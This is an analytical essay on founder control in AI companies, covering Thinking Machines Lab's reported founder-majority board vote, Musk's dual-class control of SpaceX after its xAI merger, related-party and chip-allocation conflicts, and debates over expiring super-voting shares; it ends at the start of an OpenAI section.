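In *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), law professors Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley argue that venture investors offer founders more control and job security in return for pursuing rapid growth. Venture funds make most of their profits from a few enormous successes, so they want founders to take big risks, but a founder with most of their wealth in one company may prefer to be careful.

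Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of 20 startups, and one of them returns 50 times the money, or $250 million. Rescuing a failed startup would recover perhaps $5 million. If tougher terms created even a 2% chance of losing the winner to a rival fund, the expected cost would also be $5 million.

The argument is weaker for investors who arrive late. SoftBank could not reasonably have expected a 50-fold return on money it invested in WeWork at $47 billion, because the company would have had to be worth $2.35 trillion. Returns for investors in the most highly valued AI labs are limited in the same way. These investors have less to gain from an extraordinary success than early investors do, and more to lose from a bad founder, so they ought to care more about control.

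Investors may also believe that they are paying for the founder. Paul Gompers, Will Gornall, Steven Kaplan and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020). The management team was named as the most important factor in choosing an investment by 47% of respondents, more than named any other factor. An investor who thinks this way will be slow to dismiss a founder, even with the votes to do it.

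Most venture-backed companies are not set up like WeWork. In *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020), Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko found that founders typically control the board at first, then share control with investors, with independent directors holding the deciding votes. Investors usually take control in later rounds. It is therefore unusual for a founder to still control the board after raising hundreds of millions of dollars, although founders of the most sought-after AI companies can now ask for such control.

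### Ordinary failures

Most startups do badly whether or not anyone can overrule the founder. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), by Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, covered two decades of venture-backed companies and found that almost three-quarters of founders received nothing for their shares. *The Top 12 Reasons Startups Fail* (2021), by the research firm CB Insights, examined more than 100 accounts of startup failures. Running out of cash or failing to raise more came up in 38% of them, and a lack of demand for the product in 35%.

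Those percentages probably understate governance problems. Founders and their backers wrote many of the accounts, and few founders would blame a board for failing to stop them. Companies also often run out of cash because of some other failure. WeWork, Stability AI and Builder.ai all ran short of money, and a brief account of any of them could have left out the founder.

Three famous failures cannot show that founder control makes a company more likely to fail. If founders controlled 300 of 1,000 startups, and 70% of startups failed with or without founder control, it would make no difference, yet a writer could still choose from 210 failed companies with a dominant founder. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without founder control, including those that survived. Alphabet and Meta, whose founders kept super-voting shares, would count as evidence against that claim.

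The available records add to the bias. The public learned of Neumann's leases because WeWork tried to list its shares, and of FTX's emoji approvals because Ray had to explain the bankruptcy to a court. A private startup that closes quietly, or whose founder listens to a worried director in time, rarely leaves documents like these.

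## Thinking Machines Lab: a founder who can outvote the board

Neumann and Mostaque controlled their boards indirectly, because they had enough shareholder votes to replace any director who opposed them. Mira Murati, chief executive of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly negotiated more direct control in 2025, with a board vote that outweighs all the others combined.

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until late 2024. She and other OpenAI veterans founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. That spring, The Information reported the terms of the startup's first funding round, citing documents the company had shared with potential investors. The terms gave Murati one more board vote than all other directors combined. The founding team would also hold shares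 with 100 times the ordinary vote, according to Fortune's account of the report, *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025).

Thinking Machines declined to comment, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm leading the round, did not respond to Garfinkle. The documents date from before the round closed, so the final terms may differ.

### Six votes to five

If Murati sits on a board with five other directors, who have one vote each, she has 5 + 1 = 6 votes and wins six to five even if they all oppose her. With *n* other directors, she has *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes, which is always a majority.

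Adding directors doesn't help the investors outvote Murati, because her own vote count rises by one with each new director. It would help if her number of votes were fixed.

| Other directors | A founder with six fixed votes | Murati under the reported formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wins 6–5 | Wins 6–5 |
| 6 | Ties 6–6 | Wins 7–6 |
| 9 | Loses 6–9 | Wins 10–9 |

Greg Sands of the venture firm Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that the formula solves a familiar problem for founders. Investors gain board seats with each funding round, and their directors can eventually outnumber the founders and independent directors.

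The founding team's shares carry 100 votes each, which has a similar effect on shareholder votes. The round valued the company at $10 billion before the new money, so $2 billion bought about 17% of it. If the founding team held half of all the shares, the new investors would have only about 0.3% of the shareholder votes.

But Murati shares those votes with her colleagues. Under ordinary Delaware rules, shareholders can remove a director, so she might need the founding team's support to keep her board seat. It is unclear whether it has special protection.

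### What she can decide and what she still owes

Murati's vote covers accepting an offer for the company, firing executives and approving their pay, according to The Information. The publication calls her power a veto, but a majority can also pass decisions. She could dismiss a head of research over the objections of all five other directors, or block their attempt to dismiss her. If a large compute contract came to the board, she could also approve it alone.

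A merger would ordinarily need shareholder approval too. The investors may also have kept protective provisions over a sale or a new financing, which the board vote would not override.

Even with extra votes, Murati must act in good faith, take due care and put the company's interests ahead of her own, as any director must. If she cast the deciding vote on her own pay, a shareholder could challenge it in court, and she could not count on judges' usual deference to boards. Garfinkle notes that Murati may be able to choose not to vote. Abstaining on her own pay would leave the decision to the other five directors and make it easier to defend.

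Thinking Machines is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This gives Murati more legal room to turn down a high offer. The other directors must still oversee the company, but if Murati disagrees with them, they can do little more than record their objections or resign.

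### $2 billion before the first product

Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported in June that Thinking Machines Lab had raised close to $2 billion. The company announced the round in July at a valuation of $12 billion, including the new money. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round* (McKay) lists the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD among the investors, alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Accel.

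Thinking Machines had not yet released a product, and Murati said the first would arrive within months. Investors may have learned more in private, but they had no sales or customers to check, whereas Stability AI's backers could examine its revenue. Safe Superintelligence, another startup from a former OpenAI executive, also had no product when it raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*.

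Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained to Garfinkle why an investor might accept such a deal. A company like Microsoft might pay one or two billion dollars just to hire the team. Investors usually have a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders when a company is sold. They could therefore expect to recover their capital even in the worst case, and might end up owning part of the next Google.

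That reasoning assumes Murati would agree to sell while her team was still worth buying. She reportedly rejected a $1 billion offer from Meta in mid-2025 (Observer, *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI*, 2026). Investors had little reason to regret her refusal, since the offer was half what they were putting in. But if $1 billion was the market price for the team, the investors' money was less safe than Butler supposed.

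### Compute deals far larger than the round

In March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting early in 2027. The Daily Upside notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion. That is 25 to 30 times what Thinking Machines raised in 2025.

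The company probably won't pay all of this itself, because a data-centre owner could build the site and rent it out. The announcement doesn't include the price or the amount Thinking Machines would owe if it needed less.

A second agreement followed in April, when Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would supply more computing capacity for research and model training. A source quoted by TechCrunch valued the deal in the "single-digit billions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). Even at $1 billion, the deal would equal half of the 2025 funding round.

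How the board handled either agreement is not public. Under the reported terms, Murati could have approved both without persuading another director. Nvidia made what the company called a significant investment as part of the March deal. As a shareholder, Nvidia loses money if Thinking Machines overspends on chips, but it earns money from selling them, so it is a poor check on the company's compute bill.

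### How competition produces these terms

Murati's board vote is an extreme version of terms that other AI founders have won. The founder-majority boards that Mondaq describes can come with rights that continue after the founder leaves the company. A founder who is no longer chief executive could then still choose most of the directors overseeing a successor.

Some founders also get vetoes over a sale, new financing or a change in the company's direction, which they exercise as shareholders. A director must vote in the company's interest, while a shareholder has much more freedom to vote in their own interest. A founder's shareholder veto is therefore harder to challenge in court than a board vote like Murati's, although it can only block decisions.

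Investors' vetoes have become weaker. A contract may let investors block a sale only if it pays them less than an agreed multiple of their investment. If they invested $100 million and the multiple is three, they can block a sale that pays them $250 million but not one that pays them $300 million, even if they expect the company to be worth far more in a few years.

Founders also negotiate the right to sell some of their own shares early, often on dates that reduce their tax. A founder who has already sold some shares can more easily refuse a quick sale of the company and keep funding slow research. The founder also has less to lose if the company fails.

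Competition pushes investors to accept these terms, because a fund that insists on a normal board may lose the deal to one that doesn't. Private funds worldwide had $4.63 trillion to invest in mid-2025, Mondaq reports, and many wanted stakes in the same few AI companies.

Giving up control can also look cheaper to an investor than paying a higher price. Suppose a fund puts $200 million into a $2 billion round. If the valuation before the investment rises from $10 billion to $11 billion, the fund's stake shrinks from 1.67% to 1.54%, which costs it about $15 million at the round's original price. If the fund instead accepts founder control, and thinks this adds a 5% chance of losing half its money, the expected cost is $5 million. A fund that underestimates the risk will give up control for too little in return, and may not find out for years.

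It is uncertain whether Murati's formula will spread. Sands had seen a similar arrangement in a defence AI startup's deal within the previous month. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that most investors would refuse it, but Mondaq warns that founders' lawyers cite famous deals as precedents.

Investors were still funding very young labs late in 2026. Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1.2 billion in its first round from several venture firms and more than 200 individual investors, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Its control terms are not public, but its many small investors may monitor it no more closely than FTX's investors monitored FTX.

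### Should a founder be able to win every board vote?

The best argument for Murati's terms is that research on a new kind of model may take years and earn nothing until it works, and investors who can sell the company or replace its chief executive may lose patience first. Murati had seen a sudden dismissal at OpenAI, where she served as interim chief executive for three days after the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. She later complained that the board had no transition plan, Observer reports.

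Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings made a more modest case to Garfinkle, that such terms sometimes only formalize the control a founder already has. That is plausible for a company whose investors are mainly backing one person and her team. But the argument is strongest while everyone agrees, and a board most needs its votes when the founder has made a serious mistake and won't admit it.

Okike objected that the arrangement "invalidates the core function of the board". Other directors can still advise Murati and may often persuade her, but they cannot govern the company if she can always outvote them. Investors could protect research without going this far. For example, they could agree not to force a sale or dismiss the founder without cause for five years, while the board kept its power over executive pay and large contracts.

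Murati's reported power to outvote the board is in tension with her remarks on governance. "The structure of governance in decision-making should not hinge on one person," she said in June 2026, reflecting on OpenAI. She called for checks and balances, and presented her lab's openness as a way to involve more people. Sharing tools and knowledge lets outsiders examine the company's work, but it doesn't give them or the other directors any power over its decisions.

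### The researchers who left

Murati's voting control did not stop her co-founders from leaving. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. At a meeting on 14 January 2026, Murati told staff that she had fired another co-founder, chief technology officer Barret Zoph. Co-founder Luke Metz and founding researcher Sam Schoenholz resigned by Slack message during the meeting, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all went to OpenAI.

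Accounts conflict on why Zoph left. Woo and Palazzolo, in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*, cite a person who said Murati gave poor performance and talking to competitors as her reasons. Another report said Murati had told staff the reason was "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, told her staff that OpenAI did not share those concerns. She also said Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving. Simo was defending a new hire, so her account is not neutral either.

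Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, looked for wider causes. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff said money mattered most. Established companies could offer more cash and shares that were easier to sell. Kahn and Goldman suggest that limited access to chips may also have contributed. The researcher mentioned frustration over the lab's unclear product direction too, but said the company had since resolved it.

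None of this shows that people left because Murati can outvote the board. Still, a co-founder who disagrees with her can do little except persuade her or leave, and well-paid jobs elsewhere make leaving easy.

In July 2026 the co-founder Lilian Weng left too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she cited stress and illness and rejoined OpenAI within days. That left only two of the six co-founders, and 13 of the 42 founding members had gone, according to 虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). Weng wrote in her farewell letter that she could no longer keep up the pace a startup demanded, so her exit is poor evidence of a dispute over control.

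It is unclear whether the founding members who left kept their 100-vote shares. If they did, employees of OpenAI and Meta may now be able to vote as Thinking Machines shareholders.

### Raising money again

In late 2025 Thinking Machines was seeking up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. The January departures put that plan in doubt, because investors had been paying largely for the team.

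Soumith Chintala, who had come from Meta, was the company's chief technology officer by June 2026. Thinking Machines already sold Tinker, a tool for customising other developers' models, and in July it released Inkling, its first model for broad use (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*).

By September, Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment. Accel would lead the round and Nvidia would supply about half the money, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). The details came from a briefing Andreessen Horowitz gave its own investors, and the firm benefits from a high valuation. Even $6 billion would cover only 10% to 12% of Huang's estimate of the cost of a gigawatt, so the company will probably need outside money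 again.

In November the round was about to close at $5 billion, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Thinking Machines and Accel declined to comment. At a $40 billion valuation, the new investors would own about 11% of the company. If the 2025 formula still applies, Murati will keep her majority even if they appoint directors.

Garfinkle expected that founders would have to earn such terms again in later rounds, and that investors would restore ordinary controls if results disappointed. The new round gave investors a chance to ask for those controls, but it is unclear whether they did.

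## xAI and SpaceX: one founder in control of several companies

Murati's reported board vote covers one company, while Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Until February 2026 he also ran a separate AI lab, xAI. All three companies wanted Nvidia's chips during a shortage, so investors in each had to trust Musk to treat their company fairly in its dealings with the others.

### Two mergers in under a year

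Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, which he had co-founded and left. Its best-known product is the chatbot Grok. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network Musk had acquired when it was called Twitter, and paid in shares. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's debt, which gave X's investors about 29% of the combined company.

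SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, again with shares. Press reports valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* (2026) gives the same combined value of $1.25 trillion. At those values, xAI's investors received a fifth of the combined company. Musk's other companies had already backed xAI before the purchase. SpaceX agreed to invest $2 billion in mid-2025, and Tesla invested about the same in January 2026.

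SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes both mergers as "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. It is unclear which directors approved the mergers for each side, or whether investors without ties to Musk voted separately. None of the companies was publicly traded at the time, so outsiders could not easily check the valuations.

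A founder who owns shares in both the buyer and the target can gain from a mispriced deal. Suppose he owns 40% of the buyer and 50% of the target, and the buyer overpays by $10 billion in cash. He gains $5 billion as a seller and loses $4 billion as an owner of the buyer, while the buyer's other shareholders lose $6 billion. If he owned more of the buyer than of the target, he would gain from a price that was too low.

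Courts can examine such a deal afterwards. Tesla shareholders sued Musk over its 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a solar company that he chaired. In 2022, more than five years after the purchase, a Delaware judge found that Musk had been more involved in the deal than a director with a conflict of interest should be, but that Tesla had paid a fair price.

### How 46% of the shares carry 82% of the votes

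SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $135 a share, raising a record $75 billion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). Published figures for Musk's stake and votes differ because they count different shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes in April. The prospectus put his share of the votes before the offering at 85.1%, counting unexercised options on 350 million shares. SpaceX (2026) reported that he held 82.3% without those options, after the underwriters had sold all the extra shares available to them.

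After the offering, the votes on SpaceX's one-vote Class A shares and ten-vote Class B shares divided as follows:

| Holder | Class A shares | Class B shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 0.85 billion | 5.22 billion | 53.0 billion |
| Everyone else | 6.61 billion | 0.48 billion | 11.4 billion |

The 46% of all shares listed for Musk in this table includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can vote now but will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. Without them, he holds about 40% of the shares (down from 42% before the offering) and about 78% of the votes.

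If every share carried one vote, Musk would still be hard to outvote, because his opponents would need about 93% of the remaining shares to reach a majority of all the votes. For now, the ten-vote shares make his already very strong position certain. They would make much more difference if he sold most of his stake.

The Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the eight on the board SpaceX planned for its listing. They keep this right as long as a single Class B share exists. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when sold, so Musk's sales would shrink the class as well as his stake. To control the Class B vote, he only needs more Class B shares than the other holders, who have about 477 million, or 3.6% of all SpaceX's shares. He could sell everything above that level and still choose most of the board, provided that the others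 neither bought nor created more Class B shares. In a company with ordinary ten-vote shares and no separate class election, a founder needs 9.1% of all shares to choose most of the board.

### Removing Musk, or suing him

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he holds about 92% of them. Wang and Binnie, reporting for Reuters, pointed out that removing him would effectively require his own vote.

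SpaceX is also a controlled company, meaning that it is listed and one person or group holds most of the votes for directors. It may therefore skip some of Nasdaq's rules, including those requiring a majority of independent directors and fully independent committees on pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee. SpaceX judged five of its eight directors at the listing to be independent, so it would have met the rule on board majorities anyway. But Nasdaq's definition allows directors with long ties to Musk to count as independent. Of the five, Ira Ehrenpreis also sits on Tesla's board, and Steve Jurvetson sat on it for 11 years.

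SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, about two weeks after a Delaware judge had cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla. Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the package. Texas law lets a listed company set high barriers to shareholder action, and SpaceX adopted several:

- Shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue directors on the company's behalf.
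- They need the same 3%, held for six months, to put most proposals to a vote. They must also canvass holders of at least 67% of the votes.
- Most disputes go to a Texas business court or, if another court refuses to transfer them there, to arbitration. Shareholders give up jury trials and class actions.
- A shareholder who sues a director must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing breach of the law.

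Shareholders other than Musk together hold under 18% of the votes, so nobody can canvass holders of 67% without including him. The director Antonio Gracias was the only other person in the prospectus's list of large holders with more than 3% of the shares. Smaller holders can combine their shares to reach the 3% threshold, but they would first need to find one another.

The ban on class actions may matter more to ordinary investors, because a shareholder who has lost $10,000 to a misleading statement will rarely pay lawyers to sue alone. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes the arbitration scheme as federal securities litigation without the class action. The scheme may not survive a legal challenge. SpaceX warned that its view of which courts can hear federal securities claims was untested, though a federal court had upheld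 a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

Fortune (2026) reports that California's public pension fund, CalPERS, and two New York officials objected to the terms in a letter before SpaceX published them. Bruce Herbert, an investment manager who had brought a shareholder proposal at Tesla, told Sen, Kerber and McGee that the terms close "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously". Investors still bought the shares, and by early August the price had fallen by roughly half from its peak, according to Fortune (2026). Shareholders can sell, and a falling price makes it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money, but they cannot change who runs the company.

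### What xAI costs SpaceX

SpaceX reports xAI and X together as its AI segment. According to an analysis of the prospectus by the investor Tunguz, the segment took in $3.2 billion in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on capital equipment, which was 61% of SpaceX's capital spending. The segment's operating loss was $6.4 billion, more than the $4.4 billion that the satellite-internet business Starlink earned.

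The segment's loss narrowed from about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $1.26 billion in the second. The first figure comes from jmaietta, a personal website that restates the company's figures, and the second from SiliconANGLE. The segment's capital spending rose, reaching $15.8 billion in the second quarter alone, more than in all of 2025.

By the third quarter, AI was SpaceX's largest source of revenue. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports AI revenue of $7.6 billion, mostly from renting out computing capacity, and AI capital spending of $16.4 billion. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the company made its first operating profit since going public. SpaceX still spent $19.6 billion on equipment, more than the $14.6 billion it took in from all its businesses.

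Reports conflict on SpaceX's forecast for capital spending at the end of the year. Sriram reports that the company expects spending to stay near the third-quarter level, while Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that the finance chief forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter alone. The two accounts would agree if that range covered the second half of the year.

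SpaceX investors owned part of a rocket company with a profitable satellite business, and after the merger they were also paying for a costly AI lab. Those who had wanted only rockets and satellites could do little about the change, particularly while the shares were still private. Musk may still prove right about the lab's prospects, and the third-quarter results support his case.

Some of the money goes to Valor Equity Partners, a firm run by Gracias, who is a director. Valor leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three agreements with total payments of $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the agreements. The xAI subsidiary paid Valor $2.8 billion between the start of 2025 and the end of April 2026. By comparison, WeWork had paid about $16 million under Neumann's leases when it published its prospectus. Gracias also sits on the committee that reviews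 executives' pay and suggests new directors, and he holds his seat through Musk's Class B votes. He has business reasons to want xAI to keep leasing chips and to stay on good terms with Musk, who decides how many it needs. Valor supplied real equipment, and its terms may have been fair.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the money SpaceX expected to raise was already committed, partly to repay debt held by Valor and by xAI's investors. In its prospectus, SpaceX listed AI computing, rockets and satellites as intended uses of the money, but left its managers wide discretion over how to spend it.

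SpaceX has since assigned its audit committee to review deals of more than $120,000 with directors, executives and large shareholders. A member with an interest in a deal cannot vote on it. This is better than leaving such deals to Musk, though the policy approves some types of deal in advance and Musk has enough votes to replace the committee's members.

### Renting chips to a competitor

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic, an AI lab whose model Claude competes with Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. The contract covers capacity at Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, and at a second site, Colossus II, which reports often leave out. SpaceX put the total at about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

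The price is about $3,850 a month per chip, or $5.27 an hour, including storage and networking. Three years at the full rate would bring in $45 billion, but that sum is far from certain because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months. At that point Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion, so the agreements are much more flexible than most multi-year compute contracts.

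The notice period lets Musk take the chips back if he wants them for Grok. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity to train its own models and serve Anthropic, and that it could reassign the rented chips later. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* interprets the deal as a way to earn money from idle machines. If so, xAI had bought more computing power than its models needed, at least for a while. Stability AI had made a similar mistake and hoped to rent out its surplus, but SpaceX found a customer.

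SpaceX also took on a risk like WeWork's, because its own obligations last longer than its tenant's. Anthropic could leave within three months, and SpaceX would still owe its lease payments and hold hundreds of thousands of ageing chips. At the full rate, Anthropic's payments would make up about half of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue. Rental prices were rising in 2026, so SpaceX could probably have found another tenant quickly. It would be in much more trouble if Anthropic left because the whole market had weakened.

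### Tesla's place in the queue

In early 2024 Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable building up AI and robotics at Tesla without about 25% of its votes. He wanted enough to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Without that share, he said, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. He had founded xAI the year before, so he already had another company in which to build them.

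That June, Lora Kolodny reported for CNBC that Musk had told Nvidia to divert chips from Tesla to X. She cited an Nvidia memo from December 2023 that described sending X 12,000 of Tesla's H100 chips. In exchange, Tesla would receive 12,000 chips that X had ordered for January and June 2024. Kolodny calculated that the switch delayed more than $500 million of Tesla's equipment by months. Her report linked the decision to put X ahead of Tesla to xAI, which used X's computing capacity.

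Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they "would have just sat in a warehouse". He said an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was nearly ready and would house 50,000 of them. If Tesla really had no room, the exchange may have done it very little harm, and leaving scarce chips unused would have been wasteful.

But a place near the front of Nvidia's queue was valuable, and an unrelated company would probably have asked for something in return for giving it up, such as a payment or a larger delivery later. A Tesla executive with no interest in X could have negotiated that, or confirmed that the data centre was late. When the same person represents both companies, nobody is required to argue for the one whose delivery is delayed.

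Tesla shareholders sued Musk and the company's directors in Delaware later that month. They alleged that he had built a competing business at xAI and diverted Tesla's staff and resources to it. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the chips.

SpaceX's shareholders would find a similar claim harder to bring. The company's charter lets Musk own and run competing businesses and take business opportunities elsewhere without first offering them to SpaceX. SpaceX also warned that it and Tesla had not settled the financial terms of two joint projects, Macrohard and Terafab. Terafab is meant to make chips, so the two companies will again have to decide who gets them first. SpaceX did at least disclose these conflicts in its prospectus before investors bought shares, whereas Tesla's investors learned of the exchange from a journalist.

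Bringing xAI inside SpaceX removed one such conflict, because the two now have the same shareholders. The conflict with Tesla remains.

### Who could argue with him at xAI

Musk started xAI with 11 co-founders, and at least six of them had left by mid-February 2026. Kyle Kosic went back to OpenAI in 2024. Christian Szegedy left early in 2025, and Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm. Yuhuai Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within days of the SpaceX merger.

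These departures are weak evidence of arguments with Musk. Babuschkin praised him on leaving, and AI researchers had unusually good offers from other companies, which also drew staff away from Murati's startup. A merger that gives staff shares in a company about to go public can also make it easier to leave.

The finance chief's departure is more relevant to spending. Mike Liberatore left in July 2025 after about three months and later joined OpenAI. He described working in the office seven days a week, for more than 120 hours, which might be enough to explain why he left. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the executives who had left xAI had clashed with two of Musk's advisers, Jared Birchall and John Hering, over the company's management and finances. If the report is accurate, some executives did raise objections, but they were arguing with people Musk trusted.

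Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker, took over the finances that October. A new finance chief needs time to learn which contracts bind the company and which forecasts to doubt, so rapid turnover weakens financial oversight even if nobody leaves in protest.

SpaceX, by contrast, has had the same finance chief, Bret Johnsen, since 2011. His long service does not show how often he has persuaded Musk to spend less. Musk has been primarily responsible for the other executives' pay, although the board approved their share awards.

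### Two committees for a merger with Tesla

In October 2026 Musk confirmed that SpaceX and Tesla had each set up a special committee of directors to consider combining the two companies. He called the process an "odd kabuki dance" because his conflict of interest kept him out of the discussions, according to International Business Times Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* (2026).

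Singh's *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* cites a Financial Times report that names the members of the two committees. Roelof Botha and Randy Glein represent SpaceX, while Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung represent Tesla. The committees have hired different banks. Ehrenpreis, who sits on both boards, is not among the five.

The companies judged the five to have no financial interest in the deal, but all have long ties to Musk, according to Minval Politika's *SpaceX и Tesla*, another account of the same report. One unnamed source thought it naive to think anyone could conceive, negotiate and complete the merger without him. Another said the two sides disagreed more than people assumed, which suggests the committees are doing some real bargaining.

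Tesla's investors have a stronger position than SpaceX's. Musk owned about 20% of Tesla in late 2025, and he says a merger needs the support of half of all its shareholders, including those who don't vote, so a large group of other shareholders could block a bad price. At SpaceX, Musk's votes would decide the outcome, so outside investors depend almost entirely on Botha and Glein. The companies had announced no terms by early November, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026).

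### Should super-voting shares expire?

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, is the best-known defence of arrangements like Musk's. They argue that a founder may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet assess, and that even honest, well-informed investors may disagree and stop the project too early. Control lets the founder finish it, and if it works, the other shareholders get their proportionate share of the gains.

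Starlink fits this argument well. SpaceX spent years launching thousands of satellites before the service made money, and investors with the power to stop Musk might have done so during that time. Starlink now pays for much of the rest of the company.

Goshen and Hamdani's defence of founder control applies more to business strategy than to a controller's dealings with the company. They want the law to leave a founder free to pursue a plan while protecting minority shareholders from self-dealing. On that view, Musk should be able to build a data centre that his investors think is too large. But the argument does not support letting him decide alone what SpaceX pays for xAI, or which of his companies gets chips first.

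In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control may make sense when a company goes public, but they object to making it permanent. A founder who was the best leader at 40 may not be at 70, and the industry may have changed. He may also have sold most of his shares, leaving other shareholders to bear nearly all the cost of his mistakes.

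Bebchuk and Kastiel add that a founder with a small equity stake has little reason to give up control voluntarily. If ending super-voting shares made a company worth $10 billion more, a founder with 40% of the equity would gain $4 billion, but one with 4% would gain only $400 million and might value control more than that. They propose that super-voting shares expire after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

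Research on share prices gives their argument some support. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared American companies with one and two share classes. Those with two were worth more than similar single-class companies when they listed, but on average the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented an analysis of 157 two-class listings. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent super-voting shares traded at a substantial discount to those whose extra voting rights had an expiry date.

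Neither comparison proves that permanent control lowers a company's value. Founders who accept an expiry date on their control may already run better companies, and relatively few companies in Jackson's sample had been listed for seven years. Averages are also a weak guide to an unusual company. SpaceX was 24 years old when it listed, so the years in which a founder's control helps most may already have passed. But its AI business is only a few years old, and investors still have trouble judging it.

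SpaceX's ten-vote shares have no expiry date. Musk was 54 when the company listed. If he sells shares over time, as is usual, the gap between his stake and his power will grow, and he could still choose most of the directors with a stake as small as 3.6%.

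## OpenAI: a chief executive, a board and a finance chief at odds over compute

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and has run it since 2019 without taking any shares. Unlike Musk, who can outvote everyone else at SpaceX, Altman has only one seat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023 four of the other five directors dismissed him, and within days the board agreed to take him back. Two years later he was planning some of the largest purchases of computing power any company had announced. By April 2026 OpenAI's finance chief reportedly doubted that the company could pay for them.

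### Four votes out of six

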